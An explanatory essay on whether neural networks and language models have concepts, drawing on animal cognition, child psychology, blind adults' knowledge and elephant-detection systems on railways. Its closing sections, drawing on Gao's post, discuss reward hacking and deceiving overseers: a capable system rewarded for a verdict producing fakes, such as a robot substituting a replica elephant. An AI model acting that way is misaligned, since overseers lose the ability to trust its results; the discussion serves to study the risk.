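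Beger and colleagues also compared the models' answers with the output of programs the same models had written. When a program passed the puzzle's examples but the model's separate answer was wrong, the two agreed only 21.1% of the time. Low agreement is expected, because a fully correct program must disagree with a wrong answer. It still shows that most of these mistakes did not come from writing down the wrong rule, since the model had stated a correct rule in one conversation and failed to follow it in another.

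The models learned these rules from a few examples in the prompt, but a model learns about elephants from a vast number of texts and pictures in training. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how models use new rules than of how well they understand familiar kinds of things, such as elephants.

Knowing a concept can also lead a model to overlook a mistake in its definition. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested models on definitions that researchers had made incorrect. In 78 cases, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, both with reasoning switched on, accepted a false definition that at least one model without reasoning rejected. One definition of "demand paging", a way of managing computer memory, lacked an essential condition. Claude restored the condition in its written reasoning but still rated the definition correct,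 so it evidently had the missing information but did not use it to check the text. Similarly, a model could accept a definition of elephants that omits an essential feature, because it already associates that feature with elephants.

### A sound mechanism that does not control the answer

Queloz and Beckmann accept that models can explain a concept and still misapply it, but they deny that this makes the models' understanding an illusion. GPT-4o wrote a bad rhyme in a poem, but it could explain the rhyme scheme and detect the error, so it had some understanding of rhyme. From the failed poem alone, we cannot tell whether the model lacked a mechanism for producing rhymes, did not activate it, applied it wrongly or had it overridden by other mechanisms.

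In one study, language models made mistakes in balancing brackets because unreliable mechanisms outweighed reliable ones. When researchers amplified the reliable mechanisms, accuracy rose from about zero to nearly 100%, which showed that the models already contained a working method.

The way models learn may explain why they can state a rule without following it. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining an estimate with a calculation of the last digit, but when Lindsey and colleagues asked how it had done so, it described the school method of carrying the one. They point out that a model learns to give explanations by imitating those in its training text, and learns to add through a separate process. A loss that scores only outputs rewards a good explanation and a correct sum, but not agreement between the explanation and the method. Similarly, a vision-language model can learn from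 encyclopaedias to define elephants and from captioned photographs to recognise them, without connecting the two abilities.

Queloz and Beckmann propose that a model understands what it is doing in a particular case if a sound mechanism, or several working together, produces the output. The mechanism must fit the task, and the model must apply it correctly and let it control the answer. By this standard, GPT-4o did not understand the rhyme scheme when it wrote the poem, even if it did when it explained the scheme. Queloz and Beckmann disagree with Mancoridis and colleagues about the writing of the poem less than their language suggests, but the two groups do disagree about whether the correct explanation shows any understanding.

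One could settle this for elephants by combining the two kinds of test. Researchers would have a model define an elephant, recognise one in a picture and work out that elephants share a newly discovered enzyme with other mammals, then suppress the features that were active in all three tasks. If the model then failed at all three but could still do the same tasks for horses, its answers about elephants would depend on a shared representation of them. If it failed at only one, the abilities would be largely separate, or other features would be compensating.

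## How animals and people compare

Some sceptics argue that a network learned to respond to elephants only because those responses lowered its loss, so what it learned must be a trick for lowering the loss. Defenders reply that human and animal abilities also survived because they worked. Evolution favoured brains that helped with finding food and escaping predators, and rewards keep shaping behaviour throughout an animal's life. Herrnstein, in *Biology Can Use Trained Animals*, calls it a commonplace that animals tend to do "whatever earns them reward".

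People are products of selection by results and they have concepts, so selection by results cannot rule concepts out. This answers the objection about origins, but it doesn't show that any particular network has a concept. Selection also produces abilities that fall short of concepts, such as the frog's habit of snapping at small moving things. Researchers need other evidence to find out which kind of ability training has produced, and psychologists have been looking for such evidence in animals since the 1960s.

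### Pigeons, monkeys and photographs of people

In 1964 Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland showed pigeons colour slides and rewarded them for pecking at the ones that contained people. The pigeons learned to peck quickly at those slides and hold back from the rest. They did this regardless of what the people wore, how many there were or where they stood, and they also succeeded with photographs they had not seen before.

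This is close to how a classifier is trained, because the reward depended only on whether the bird pecked, just as a loss depends only on a network's outputs. The choice of ordinary photographs was deliberate. Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976) explain that psychologists had found it easier to use simple artificial stimuli, assuming that animals learn to tell all kinds of things apart in the same way. Herrnstein and his colleagues thought this assumption might be false, and that researchers had to bring natural categories into the laboratory to test it.

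When an animal sorts natural photographs successfully, it is not always clear what it has learned (Herbranson et al., 2017). In 1988, D'Amato and Van Sant trained capuchin monkeys to distinguish slides that contained people from slides that did not, and the monkeys did well with new slides. But the researchers traced some of the monkeys' mistakes to reddish patches in slides without people. The monkeys had apparently learned that such patches often go with people, much as a classifier learns that grey wrinkled skin goes with elephants. These errors don't show that redness was the only cue the monkeys used, just as a network's mistake about a cat with elephant skin doesn't show that the network ignores shape.

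### What an animal must do to earn the word "concept"

In 1950 the behaviourists Fred Keller and William Schoenfeld proposed that "concept" refers only to an organism's behaviour and the conditions in which it occurs. On this definition, a pigeon that reliably picks out photographs of people would have the concept of a person, and a classifier that reliably recognises elephants would have the concept of an elephant.

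Many comparative psychologists now distinguish several achievements that this definition treats as one. The table applies their distinctions to an animal trained with elephants.

| What the animal has learned | How it behaves | Example with elephants |
|---|---|---|
| a perceptual category | responds to new things that look like the old ones | picks out new photographs of elephants |
| an associative category | treats unlike things alike because they have led to the same result | gives the response it learned for photographs of elephants to a recording of their calls |
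| an abstract concept | applies a relation, such as "same", to unfamiliar things | reports that two elephants match and that an elephant and a teapot do not |

A perceptual category is enough to explain the results with photographs of people. The tests for abstract concepts are stricter, but they concern relations between things, so an animal could pass them with coloured shapes and still have no concept of an elephant.

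Allen and Hauser (1991) instead considered which other kinds of behaviour go with concepts in people. Ants illustrate why sorting is not enough. Some species carry dead nestmates out of the nest in response to oleic acid, which decaying bodies give off. They will also carry out a struggling live ant that an experimenter has daubed with the acid, so removing the dead does not show that they have a concept of death.

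The philosopher Colin Allen later proposed conditions that the ants would fail. On his account, it is reasonable to credit an animal with a concept if it can tell some instances of the concept from other things, detect some of its own mistakes in doing so, and learn from detecting them. The experiments with pigeons and monkeys could not test the last two conditions, because the animals could learn from the rewards which responses were wrong and did not need to detect their mistakes themselves.

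### A raccoon that looks like a skunk

Children can explain their answers, so psychologists can ask them directly whether an animal's appearance determines what it is. In experiments Frank Keil published in 1989, children heard about doctors who altered a raccoon. According to the science video publisher JoVE, the animal ended up black with a white stripe and had implanted glands that made it smell like a skunk. The children then decided whether it was a raccoon or a skunk. In JoVE's version of the scoring, a child gets 3 points for keeping to the original animal and 2 for being unsure. Other stories involved artefacts, such as a tyre made into a shoe.

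Older children said that the animal was still a raccoon, although they readily accepted that the tyre had become a shoe. Younger children tended to judge both by appearance. *You are what you're for* (Zhang, She and colleagues, 2023) quotes one kindergartner as saying "it looks like a skunk, it smells like a skunk". Young children often stick to this answer even when told that the animal's parents were raccoons.

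The age at which children succeed depends on the story. Rakoczy and Cacchione (2018) say that children are firm about such cases from the age of 4 or 5. Susan Gelman's *Childhood Essentialism* (2025) gives the same age for easier changes, such as making a porcupine look like a cactus, but 7 or 8 for the raccoon. Adults are not entirely consistent either. Zhang and colleagues describe one study in which people classified an animal as a new kind once it both looked and acted like one. In another, people who read about a bee that scientists had altered to look like a spider tended to call it a bee if it still made honey and a spider if it spun webs.

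Few people would conclude that a five-year-old who fails Keil's test has no concept of a raccoon, partly because children of that age pass other tests of whether they look beyond appearances. In an experiment Gelman describes, children learned one fact about a flamingo and a different one about a bat, then had to say which was true of a blackbird that looked like the bat. They chose the fact about the flamingo because they had heard that the flamingo and the blackbird were both birds. Children of that age also expect a rabbit raised by monkeys to prefer carrots to bananas. It would be unfair to deny a network the concept of an elephant only because an elephant disguised as a rhinoceros fools it, but an ordinary picture classifier has no comparable successes on other tests.

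Passing Keil's test doesn't require correct beliefs about biology. Gelman calls the belief in a hidden essence a cognitive bias. People assume that something inside every tiger makes it a tiger, usually without knowing what it is. But biologists have found no inner property that all members of a species share and nothing else has. If a network had the human concept of an elephant, that concept might therefore include the same mistake.

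### Are children's labels only another cue?

Psychologists have had much the same argument about children as others are having about networks. Vladimir Sloutsky and colleagues suggested that when children extend a fact from a flamingo to a blackbird, they are judging by similarity as usual, not reasoning about kinds. On their account, hearing both animals called "bird" makes them seem more alike because they share a sound.

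To separate the two explanations, Sloutsky's group invented creatures called ziblets and flurps. A creature's name depended on the ratio of its buttons to its fingers, regardless of its overall appearance. After children had learned this rule, the researchers asked them to extend new facts from one creature to another without hearing the names. The children mostly relied on appearance.

Gelman objects that the rule was unfamiliar and demanding, and that the creatures were unlike real animals. When she and Davidson used clearly distinct categories and an easier rule, children consistently relied on the category. The two results are compatible if children go by an animal's kind when they can easily work it out, and by its appearance when they can't. This also fits Gelman's observation that young children draw sophisticated inferences when a trusted adult has named a thing, but often go by its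 shape when they have to classify it themselves.

Networks may perform differently on different tasks, as children do, so failure to recognise an elephant is only weak evidence that a network or a child cannot make inferences about elephants.

### Keil's stories for language models

Zhang and colleagues gave Keil's stories and others like them to GPT-3 and BLOOM, two early language models, and collected 50 answers for each version. On Keil's stories, GPT-3's answers matched the usual human answer 49% of the time and BLOOM's 42%. On one set of stories about animals raised by another species, GPT-3's answers matched people's only 7% of the time.

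The researchers then wrote new stories for a larger version of GPT-3, in which scientists try to turn one thing into another, such as a chicken into a worm. Changing a thing's appearance made the model 26 percentage points more likely to say that the thing had become something new, across living things, artefacts and natural things such as clouds. Changing what it was made of had an effect of 46 points. In a separate experiment, changing what the thing was for had an effect of 80 points, compared with 11 for appearance.

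These results count against the idea that a language model must classify things by their described looks. They are weaker evidence that GPT-3 reasoned about kinds. The researchers had asked GPT-3 what each thing was for, and for a chicken they used "to produce eggs". A model could connect eggs with "chicken" without any idea of what makes an animal a chicken. But the stories also described appearance by naming an animal, as in "looked like a chicken", so word association should have favoured appearance too. It is also unclear what an elephant is for, and Keil's older children did not need to know what raccoons are for.

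A current model might do much better simply because Keil's experiments are famous, so its training text probably contains both the raccoon story and the expected answer. *Bears, all bears, and some bears* (2026) uses invented properties to avoid this problem, with a different kind of question. A vision-language model is shown a picture of a bear, told that all bears have "the T9 hormone", and asked whether this bear has it. The test uses 50 animate and 50 inanimate categories, and includes only those the models could already identify. The same design would work for a question about the unfamiliar enzyme that all mammals share, using a picture of an elephant and a statement about mammals.

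### Elephants known without sight

People who are blind from birth have never seen an elephant, much as language models trained only on text have never processed a picture of one. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) compared 20 such people with sighted adults. Participants ordered animals by size and height, sorted 30 of them by shape, skin texture and colour, and answered questions about particular features.

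The blind and sighted participants shared a good deal of knowledge. For example, 15 of the 20 blind participants and 19 of the 20 sighted ones judged elephants to be bigger than rhinoceroses. But 30% of the blind participants said that elephants have fur, while over 95% of the sighted ones said that elephants have skin. Even more of the blind participants said that rhinoceroses (45%) and hippopotamuses (50%) have fur.

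If blind people learn such things from descriptions, they should know most about the properties that sighted people find easiest to describe. To test this, the researchers had sighted people describe the groups they had made, and scored the descriptions from 0 to 1. The score is higher when people use few words and choose the same ones.

| Property | Ease of description | Correlation between blind and sighted groups' sorting |
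|---|---|---|
| shape | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| skin texture | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| colour | 0.47 | 0.35 |

Sighted people consistently put elephants in a grey group with dolphins, pigeons and rhinoceroses. The blind participants formed no such group, even though "elephants are grey" is a short and common description.

Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. Most land mammals have fur, so someone who knows that elephants are mammals could reasonably infer that they have fur too. Colour depends less on kind, since polar bears, swans and sheep are all white. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe has the most different shape, 65% of sighted people chose the parrot, but 63% of blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that is not a bird. Inference was sometimes more accurate than sight. More blind than sighted people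 correctly said that sharks have scales, which are too fine to see easily.

Another possible explanation goes back to the philosopher John Locke. Blind people know shapes and textures by touch, so descriptions of these can draw on experience in a way that descriptions of colour cannot. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule this out.

Whatever the explanation, the blind participants' mistake about fur differs from the monkeys' mistake about reddish patches. The monkeys seem to have classified images by a cue, whereas the blind participants inferred a property from what they knew about the category. Their error is good evidence that they have a concept of elephants that supports inference. It also shows that someone can have a concept of elephants and still be wrong about something obvious to anyone who has seen one.

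People can learn which colours go with which words without seeing, and text-trained models can reproduce many such pairs. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues note in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025) that GPT-4 gives brown for aardvarks and pink for axolotls. In one study they cite, only half of the blind participants called polar bears white. A model may score higher than blind people because it has retained far more text, so its score doesn't show that it is better at working out what animals look like.

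To study inference about colour, Hauptman and colleagues asked 19 blind adults, 59 sighted adults and a text-only version of GPT-4 how many colours manufactured objects were likely to have. The objects came in pairs, such as a fairy tale book, whose colours help to attract children, and an instruction manual, whose colours might distract. Both groups of people and GPT-4 gave higher numbers for objects like the fairy tale book. Individual sighted people's answers correlated on average at 0.72 with those of a separate sighted group, and blind people's at 0.59. GPT-4's answers correlated at about 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted people.

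The explanations differed more than the numbers did. A blind participant said that fairy tale books are for children and that colours attract their attention. GPT-4 gave a similar reason for the book, but its explanation for the manual began "Most I've seen", although GPT-4 had never seen one. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether GPT-4 has a causal model of why objects have the colours they do or is imitating such reasoning from memory.

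### Noticing and correcting a mistake

Rewards and losses are parallel in how a learner acquires an ability, but the parallel may not extend to what the learner can do when that ability fails. People can act to check what they saw, but a classifier trained on a fixed set of photographs can't. The pigeons couldn't either, because they could only choose whether to peck, so the experiments may not have revealed abilities that pigeons use outside the laboratory.

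It is harder to show that acting in the world gives people better concepts. Big Think's *Young children trounce large language models in a simple problem-solving task* reports a 2023 study in which participants had to choose a ruler, a teapot or a stove to draw a circle. The teapot works because one can trace around its base. On such problems, children chose correctly about 85% of the time and GPT-4 76%, a smaller gap than the headline suggests. Children may succeed because they have handled teapots, but the comparison doesn't isolate that cause, and GPT-4 is now several generations old.

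Allen's conditions show a clearer difference. A language model can sometimes detect its own mistake, as GPT-4o did with its bad rhyme, so it can meet the second condition. But noticing a mistake doesn't normally change the model's weights. The model can use the correction for the rest of the conversation, but not in later ones unless its developers include it in further training. A child who notices that she has mistaken a boulder for an elephant may look more carefully the next time.

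People also accept corrections from those who know more. Gelman reports that two-year-olds who heard an adult call a pterodactyl a dinosaur concluded that it did not live in a nest, even though it looked like a bird. The children treated the label as information about the animal, whereas a picture classifier is only trained to match the label.

This difference is much smaller for language models, because their training text contains the experts' reasons as well as their labels. The rock hyrax looks like a large guinea pig, but zoologists count it among the elephant's closest living relatives. Most people who know this read it or heard it from someone else, and a model can also learn it from text. A harder test is whether the model expects a newly discovered feature of elephants to be more likely in hyraxes than in guinea pigs.

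## When matching outputs is enough in practice

A railway that wants to avoid hitting elephants has little reason to care whether its cameras' software has the concept of an elephant. It wants alerts when elephants approach the track and few false alarms. A long-standing view in philosophy holds that if any machine's outputs match those of someone who has a concept, how the machine produces them makes no practical difference.

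### Judging a machine by what it does

Alan Turing gave the classic statement of this view in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He considered the question "Can machines think?" and refused to answer it by studying how people ordinarily use the words, since that would reduce it to an opinion poll. He replaced it with a question about a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would choose wrongly as often if a machine took the man's place.

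Turing's game is harder than an exam with fixed questions. The interrogator can ask anything and base each question on the last answer, so a machine that relied on a proxy would face someone looking for its weak points.

Daniel Dennett, whose idea of a real pattern Freeborn uses, made a similar proposal about beliefs. We take what he called the intentional stance when we predict what something will do by assuming that it has beliefs and goals and acts sensibly on them. Someone playing chess against a computer can predict its moves better by asking which move would help it win than by studying its circuits. Dennett held that if this strategy predicts a system's behaviour reliably in a wide range of situations, the system really has beliefs, and there is no further fact to discover.

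On Dennett's view, a concept still differs from a proxy, but the difference is one of behaviour, and it shows only if we look at enough situations. Suppose a warning system sounds for elephants and also for grey boulders at dusk. We would predict its behaviour better by assuming it detects large grey shapes than by assuming it recognises elephants. Networks with equal outputs but different insides, such as the two that drew the same skull, differ in a way that matters only if they later behave differently, for instance after further training.

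### Cameras beside the track at Madukkarai

Two railway lines cross a forest at Madukkarai, in the south Indian state of Tamil Nadu. According to the Tamil Nadu government's *Tamil Nadu launches state of the-Art AI enabled Elephant collision prevention system* (2024), trains had killed 11 elephants there since 2008. The state put up 12 towers with thermal and ordinary cameras along the most dangerous seven kilometres, covering 150 metres on each side of the track. Software processes the footage, and staff in a control room pass warnings to train drivers.

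By July 2026, the system had produced more than 7,100 alerts, and drivers had slowed or stopped more than 3,280 times. Prokerala's *AI surveillance helps prevent elephant deaths on Coimbatore railway stretch* (2026) reports that officials counted nearly 9,500 safe crossings and no deaths. None of these figures measures how many elephants the cameras missed.

The absence of deaths is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. Eleven deaths in about 16 years averages 0.7 a year. If deaths had continued at that rate, independently of one another, the chance of none in two and a half years would have been about 18%. One train can kill several elephants in a herd, so the true chance was probably higher.

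The cameras were also only one of several precautions. In *AI-based alerts aided around 7K safe jumbo crossings in Coimbatore*, the journalist V. Ashok Kumar mentions 25 watchers who patrol the tracks, six underpasses, and, along three kilometres of one line, a fence that has led elephants to use the underpasses. He also reports that a train killed an elephant a few kilometres away, across the border in Kerala. That death fits the claim that the precautions at Madukkarai work, but it doesn't show how much the software contributes.

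A perceptual proxy could work well in such a system. The cameras don't move, so the background stays much the same, and few other things near the track are as large and warm as an elephant. If the software mistakes a gaur, a species of large wild cattle, for an elephant, slowing the train is still sensible. Staff can also look at the footage before they call a driver. The software doesn't need to represent elephants as mammals or recognise one in a drawing to do this job.

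### How good the proxy has to be

*Promoting Human-Elephant Coexistence through Integration of AI, Real-Time Alerts, and Rapid Response* (Rastogi et al., 2024) describes a trial in which 30 cameras near villages in West Bengal sent alerts to forest staff. The forest department mainly wanted to avoid missing elephants, so the researchers set each camera to report an elephant whenever its software estimated at least a 0.20 probability that one was present. A second model on a server then removed false alarms.

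A low threshold makes sense when a miss costs more than a false alarm. If p is the probability that an elephant is present, an alert is worthwhile when:

p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

If the probabilities are accurate and a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the right threshold is 0.20. False alarms can do harm even when nobody acts on them. Dertien, Negi and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating human–wildlife conflict and monitoring endangered tigers*, warn that too many of them could lead people to ignore the alerts.

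The West Bengal cameras recorded 266 elephant events and 33,217 events with people. The system forwarded only seven of the events with people, along with 27 of other animals. Rastogi and colleagues report that every elephant event exceeded the threshold, but an elephant that never triggered a camera's motion sensor would not appear in the data. Elephants killed or injured no one in the monitored area during the trial, compared with 12 deaths and 18 injuries over the same months of the previous four years. Staff reached the animals in an average of 18 minutes, down from about three hours. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the cameras.

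Some proxies are too crude even for this purpose. Kumar, Peelam and colleagues (2026), in *Smart Railway Obstruction Detection System using IoT and Computer Vision*, built a cheap detector from a network whose 20 categories did not include elephants. When the network found a cow, horse or sheep that filled at least a quarter of the picture, the program called it an elephant. A second detector used a network trained on more than 2,500 labelled railway pictures, some of them of elephants. The researchers compared the two by their F1 score:

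F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the proportion of "elephant" answers that are right, and recall is the proportion of elephants the detector finds. The size rule scored 14.8% and the trained network 83.5%. The network also ran on better hardware and received sharper pictures, so the method was not the only difference between them. The network may also rely on a proxy, such as skin or outline, but if so, its proxy is much better than size. The field tests used people as intruders, so they provide little evidence about detecting live elephants.

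Kumar, Peelam and colleagues also describe Gajraj, an Indian Railways system that detects elephants from vibrations in optical fibres beside the track rather than from pictures. They report an accuracy of over 90%, though with many false alarms.

How accurate or fast a system must be depends on its use. *New AI wildlife camera developed to improve conservation* (2023) describes a pilot in Gabon in which the software recognised elephants with 82% accuracy and alerts took seven minutes on average to reach rangers. That may be good enough for a patrol looking for poachers. But in seven minutes, a train travelling at 60 kilometres an hour would cover the whole monitored stretch at Madukkarai.

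### Adding up the harm

We can state exactly when matching outputs is enough. Let s be a kind of situation and f(s) the number of times it arises in a year. Let d(s) be the rate at which the detector's output differs from that of an attentive person who has the concept and sees the same footage. Let c(s) be the average cost of each difference. Then:

expected harm = Σ f(s) × d(s) × c(s)

The expected harm from a detector's disagreements with people is the sum of the harm in every situation, weighted by how likely each situation is. Matching outputs is good enough when this total is small compared with the effort needed to reduce it. A detector can therefore be good enough even if it disagrees with people completely in situations that never arise or where the disagreement does no harm.

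Two imaginary detectors spot elephants in different ways. BULK responds to large warm shapes, while KIND uses the animal's build and movements and so comes closer to a person's judgement. When an elephant is in clear view, they give the same answers, including the same rare mistakes. All the numbers are invented, and the harm of slowing a train needlessly is set at 1.

| Situation | BULK differs from a person | KIND differs from a person | Cost of each difference |
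|---|---|---|---|
| elephant in clear view | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| elephant half hidden by bushes | 50% | 1% | 1,000 |
| boulder still warm from the sun, no elephant | 90% | 1% | 1 |

The railway has cleared the bushes along its old line, so a half-hidden elephant appears there only once in five years. It then installs the same detectors on a new line, where bushes grow right up to the track and boulders are common.

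| Situation | Events a year, old line | Harm, BULK | Harm, KIND | Events a year, new line | Harm, BULK | Harm, KIND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear view | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 2,700 | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| half hidden | 0.2 | 100 | 2 | 300 | 150,000 | 3,000 |
| warm boulder | 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 900 | 10 |
| Total | | 3,101 | 3,002 | | 153,600 | 5,710 |

On the old line, BULK causes only about 3% more harm than KIND. If KIND cost an extra 200 a year to run, BULK would be the better choice. A test on a year's footage would include about one event where the two were likely to disagree, so it could easily fail to show the difference.

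On the new line, BULK does 27 times as much harm as KIND. The detectors and the harm from each type of mistake are the same as before, but the frequencies have changed, which is called distribution shift. The 2023 review *Elephants and algorithms* notes that camera-trap classifiers reach accuracies of around 90% but have struggled in new environments. Detectors are likely to be moved to new places more often. In November 2026, the Madras High Court told Kerala to follow Tamil Nadu and put AI cameras on its forest railways within two months, according to the Tamil-language newspaper Daily Thanthi.

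Distribution shift is dangerous mainly when nobody checks for it. A week's footage from the new line would contain about six half-hidden elephants and 19 warm boulders. Operators who checked the detector's output against the footage would soon find the problem, and could then cut back the bushes, retrain BULK or buy KIND.

Better recognition can't reduce every kind of harm. *AI-Assisted Intrusion Detection and Wildlife Conservation* (2026) reports that in December 2025 a train in Assam killed seven elephants outside the area covered by the detection system. Even a detector with a perfect concept of an elephant would not have saved them unless someone had installed it there.

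### When someone looks for the mistakes

So far, the situations have arisen for reasons unrelated to the detector's weaknesses. That changes if someone searches for inputs that the detector gets wrong. Suppose thieves want to stop goods trains on the old line. They discover that a heated sheet on a frame always triggers BULK, although anyone watching the footage could see that it was not an elephant. Heated sheets never appeared beside the track before, so they added nothing to the expected harm. If the thieves now use one 200 times a year and each stop costs 500, the harm from this situation alone is:

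200 × 1.00 × 500 = 100,000

The sheet doesn't trigger KIND, but the thieves can try other objects until they find a crude jointed dummy that triggers it 80% of the time. The harm is then 80,000. KIND was nearly always right on ordinary footage and handled the new line well, but it has lost most of its advantage.

If the searcher wants what does the most damage, and can make N attempts once the search is over, the expected harm is roughly:

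N × the largest value of d(s) × c(s) among the situations the searcher can create

The formula no longer includes the ordinary frequencies. A mistake that is ordinarily rare can therefore have a large effect, because the searcher can make it common.

A low error rate gives little protection against a patient search. Suppose that a detector is wrong about one in a million of the objects that the thieves could put in front of a camera. If they try n objects at random, the chance of finding at least one that works is:

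1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

This chance is 0.3% with 3,000 tries and 99.3% with five million. Nobody could set up five million objects beside a railway, but a program can test that many pictures on a copy of the detector. The program can also do much better than guessing by keeping changes that raise the score and building on them.

A detector's inner workings therefore matter most in practice when someone is searching for a way to fool it. Operators can estimate the harm in ordinary use from a sample of footage, but no sample can show that the search will fail. They need some reason to think that the detector responds to elephants and not to a cue that someone can fake. Without one, they can make searching harder by limiting attempts or having a person check each alert. At Madukkarai, thieves would have to fool the staff as well as the software.

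No one has shown that elephants search for gaps in a camera system in this way, but they do adapt. Rastogi and colleagues note that elephants get used to sirens and other deterrents, and that cameras have to hang out of reach or elephants will destroy them.

### Pictures that maximise a score

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for pictures that a network trained on ImageNet would score highly. Their program started with random pictures, changed one at random and ran the result through the network. If the new picture scored higher than every earlier one for any of the 1,000 categories, the program kept it as the best so far for that category. It repeated this thousands of times.

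The result depended on how the program built its pictures. When it changed pixels separately, the champions looked like television static. After 20,000 generations their median score was only 21.59%, but for 45 categories the network was at least 99% confident. The program did better when it evolved small networks that drew the pictures, like those that visitors to Picbreeder bred. These produced regular patterns in which most people would not have recognised the objects, but the median score reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about the same as for natural photographs.

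Many of the patterns made some sense once a person knew the category. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. The program only had to produce features that distinguished the category from the others, without assembling them into a whole object. An "elephant" might likewise be just a repeated patch of grey wrinkles. The researchers found that removing some of the repeated parts often lowered the score slightly, which suggests that the network was adding up local evidence. Some pictures also fooled a second network with a different design, so the weakness was not limited to one set of weights.

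Nguyen and colleagues tried to make networks that read handwritten digits harder to fool by retraining them on the fooling pictures, labelled as such. The retrained networks recognised those pictures, but the program still found new ones that fooled them, even after many rounds of retraining. The researchers suspected that larger datasets and more categories would help, because the ImageNet network was harder to fool about dogs and cats, which its training data covered in the most detail.

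That network is more than a decade old, and it had to assign every image to one of its 1,000 categories. A current vision-language model can answer that a picture shows nothing recognisable, but it might not do so when the picture was made to fool it.

Gradient descent can find images that fool a detector even when no criminal or researcher is looking for them. If engineers train a picture generator to raise a detector's "elephant" score, the generator may learn to draw elephants, or whatever the detector mistakes for them.

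### A good enough fake

If a detector always gave the answer a person would give, the expected harm, as defined above, would be zero. The AI researcher Leo Gao argues in *Some thoughts on human abstractions* (2023) that even this would not be enough if a powerful system were optimising against the detector. Gao's example is a tree, but the argument works the same way for an elephant.

People decide whether something is an elephant by looking at it and perhaps listening to it. A network trained on what people write or how they label pictures does better if it can predict these judgements, so training encourages it to model how people make them. But when a fake is good enough to fool people, they write "elephant", and a network that answered "not an elephant" would have a higher loss. Training therefore favours the concept of what people would call an elephant over the concept of what actually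 is one.

Gao considers defining "actually an elephant" as the verdict people would reach after studying the animal more closely. One argument for this definition is that people are trying to refer to real elephants and would correct themselves if they learned more. But this process might never settle on an answer, might settle on the wrong one, or might take far too long. Even the right answer would be less useful for predicting what people do now, because people act on what they currently believe.

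Asking the network whether the thing is really an elephant doesn't help either, because the network learned what "really" means from the same people, so the same problem arises with that word. Gao sees some hope in the possibility that the network may need the concept of an actual elephant for its own predictions about the world, because some concepts are useful to any good predictor. Training might then connect the word to that concept more easily than it could build a separate model of human verdicts. This is close to the natural abstraction hypothesis. But Gao expects the concepts of very capable systems to become less like human ones, which would make the connection harder to find.

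A commenter on the post asked whether the ordinary human procedure might still be good enough for some purposes, such as having an honest and controllable system help build its successor: "If we aren't optimizing super hard, maybe that works well enough?" Gao agreed this was plausible. The post was about the limiting case of extremely capable systems, and it disputed the claim that things will go well as long as such a system contains human concepts somewhere inside it.

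Both positions are consistent with the railway calculation. Lifelike false elephants almost never appear when nothing is searching for them, so a detector that shares people's mistakes does hardly any harm. But if a capable system is rewarded for producing the verdict "elephant", fakes become common because they are an easier way to earn the reward. The harm then comes from cases where the detector and the person make the same mistake, which a measure based on their differences cannot detect.

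Another commenter expected the problem to disappear once models act in the world and receive rewards from a person who watches the results. To win approval for cutting down a tree, such a model would have to learn which real things the person's words refer to. Gao replied that the person could still be fooled, for example if the model cut down a tree and put a papier-mâché one in its place. A robot told to keep an elephant in its enclosure could earn its reward by putting a convincing replica there after the animal escaped.

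Feedback from the world makes faking harder. A keeper who feeds the elephant would notice within a day that a papier-mâché one wasn't eating, so a fake would also have to eat. Each further check, such as a blood test, rules out more fakes and leaves the more convincing ones. Whether the checks are enough depends on how much effort the system can put into passing them, compared with how much people can put into designing them.
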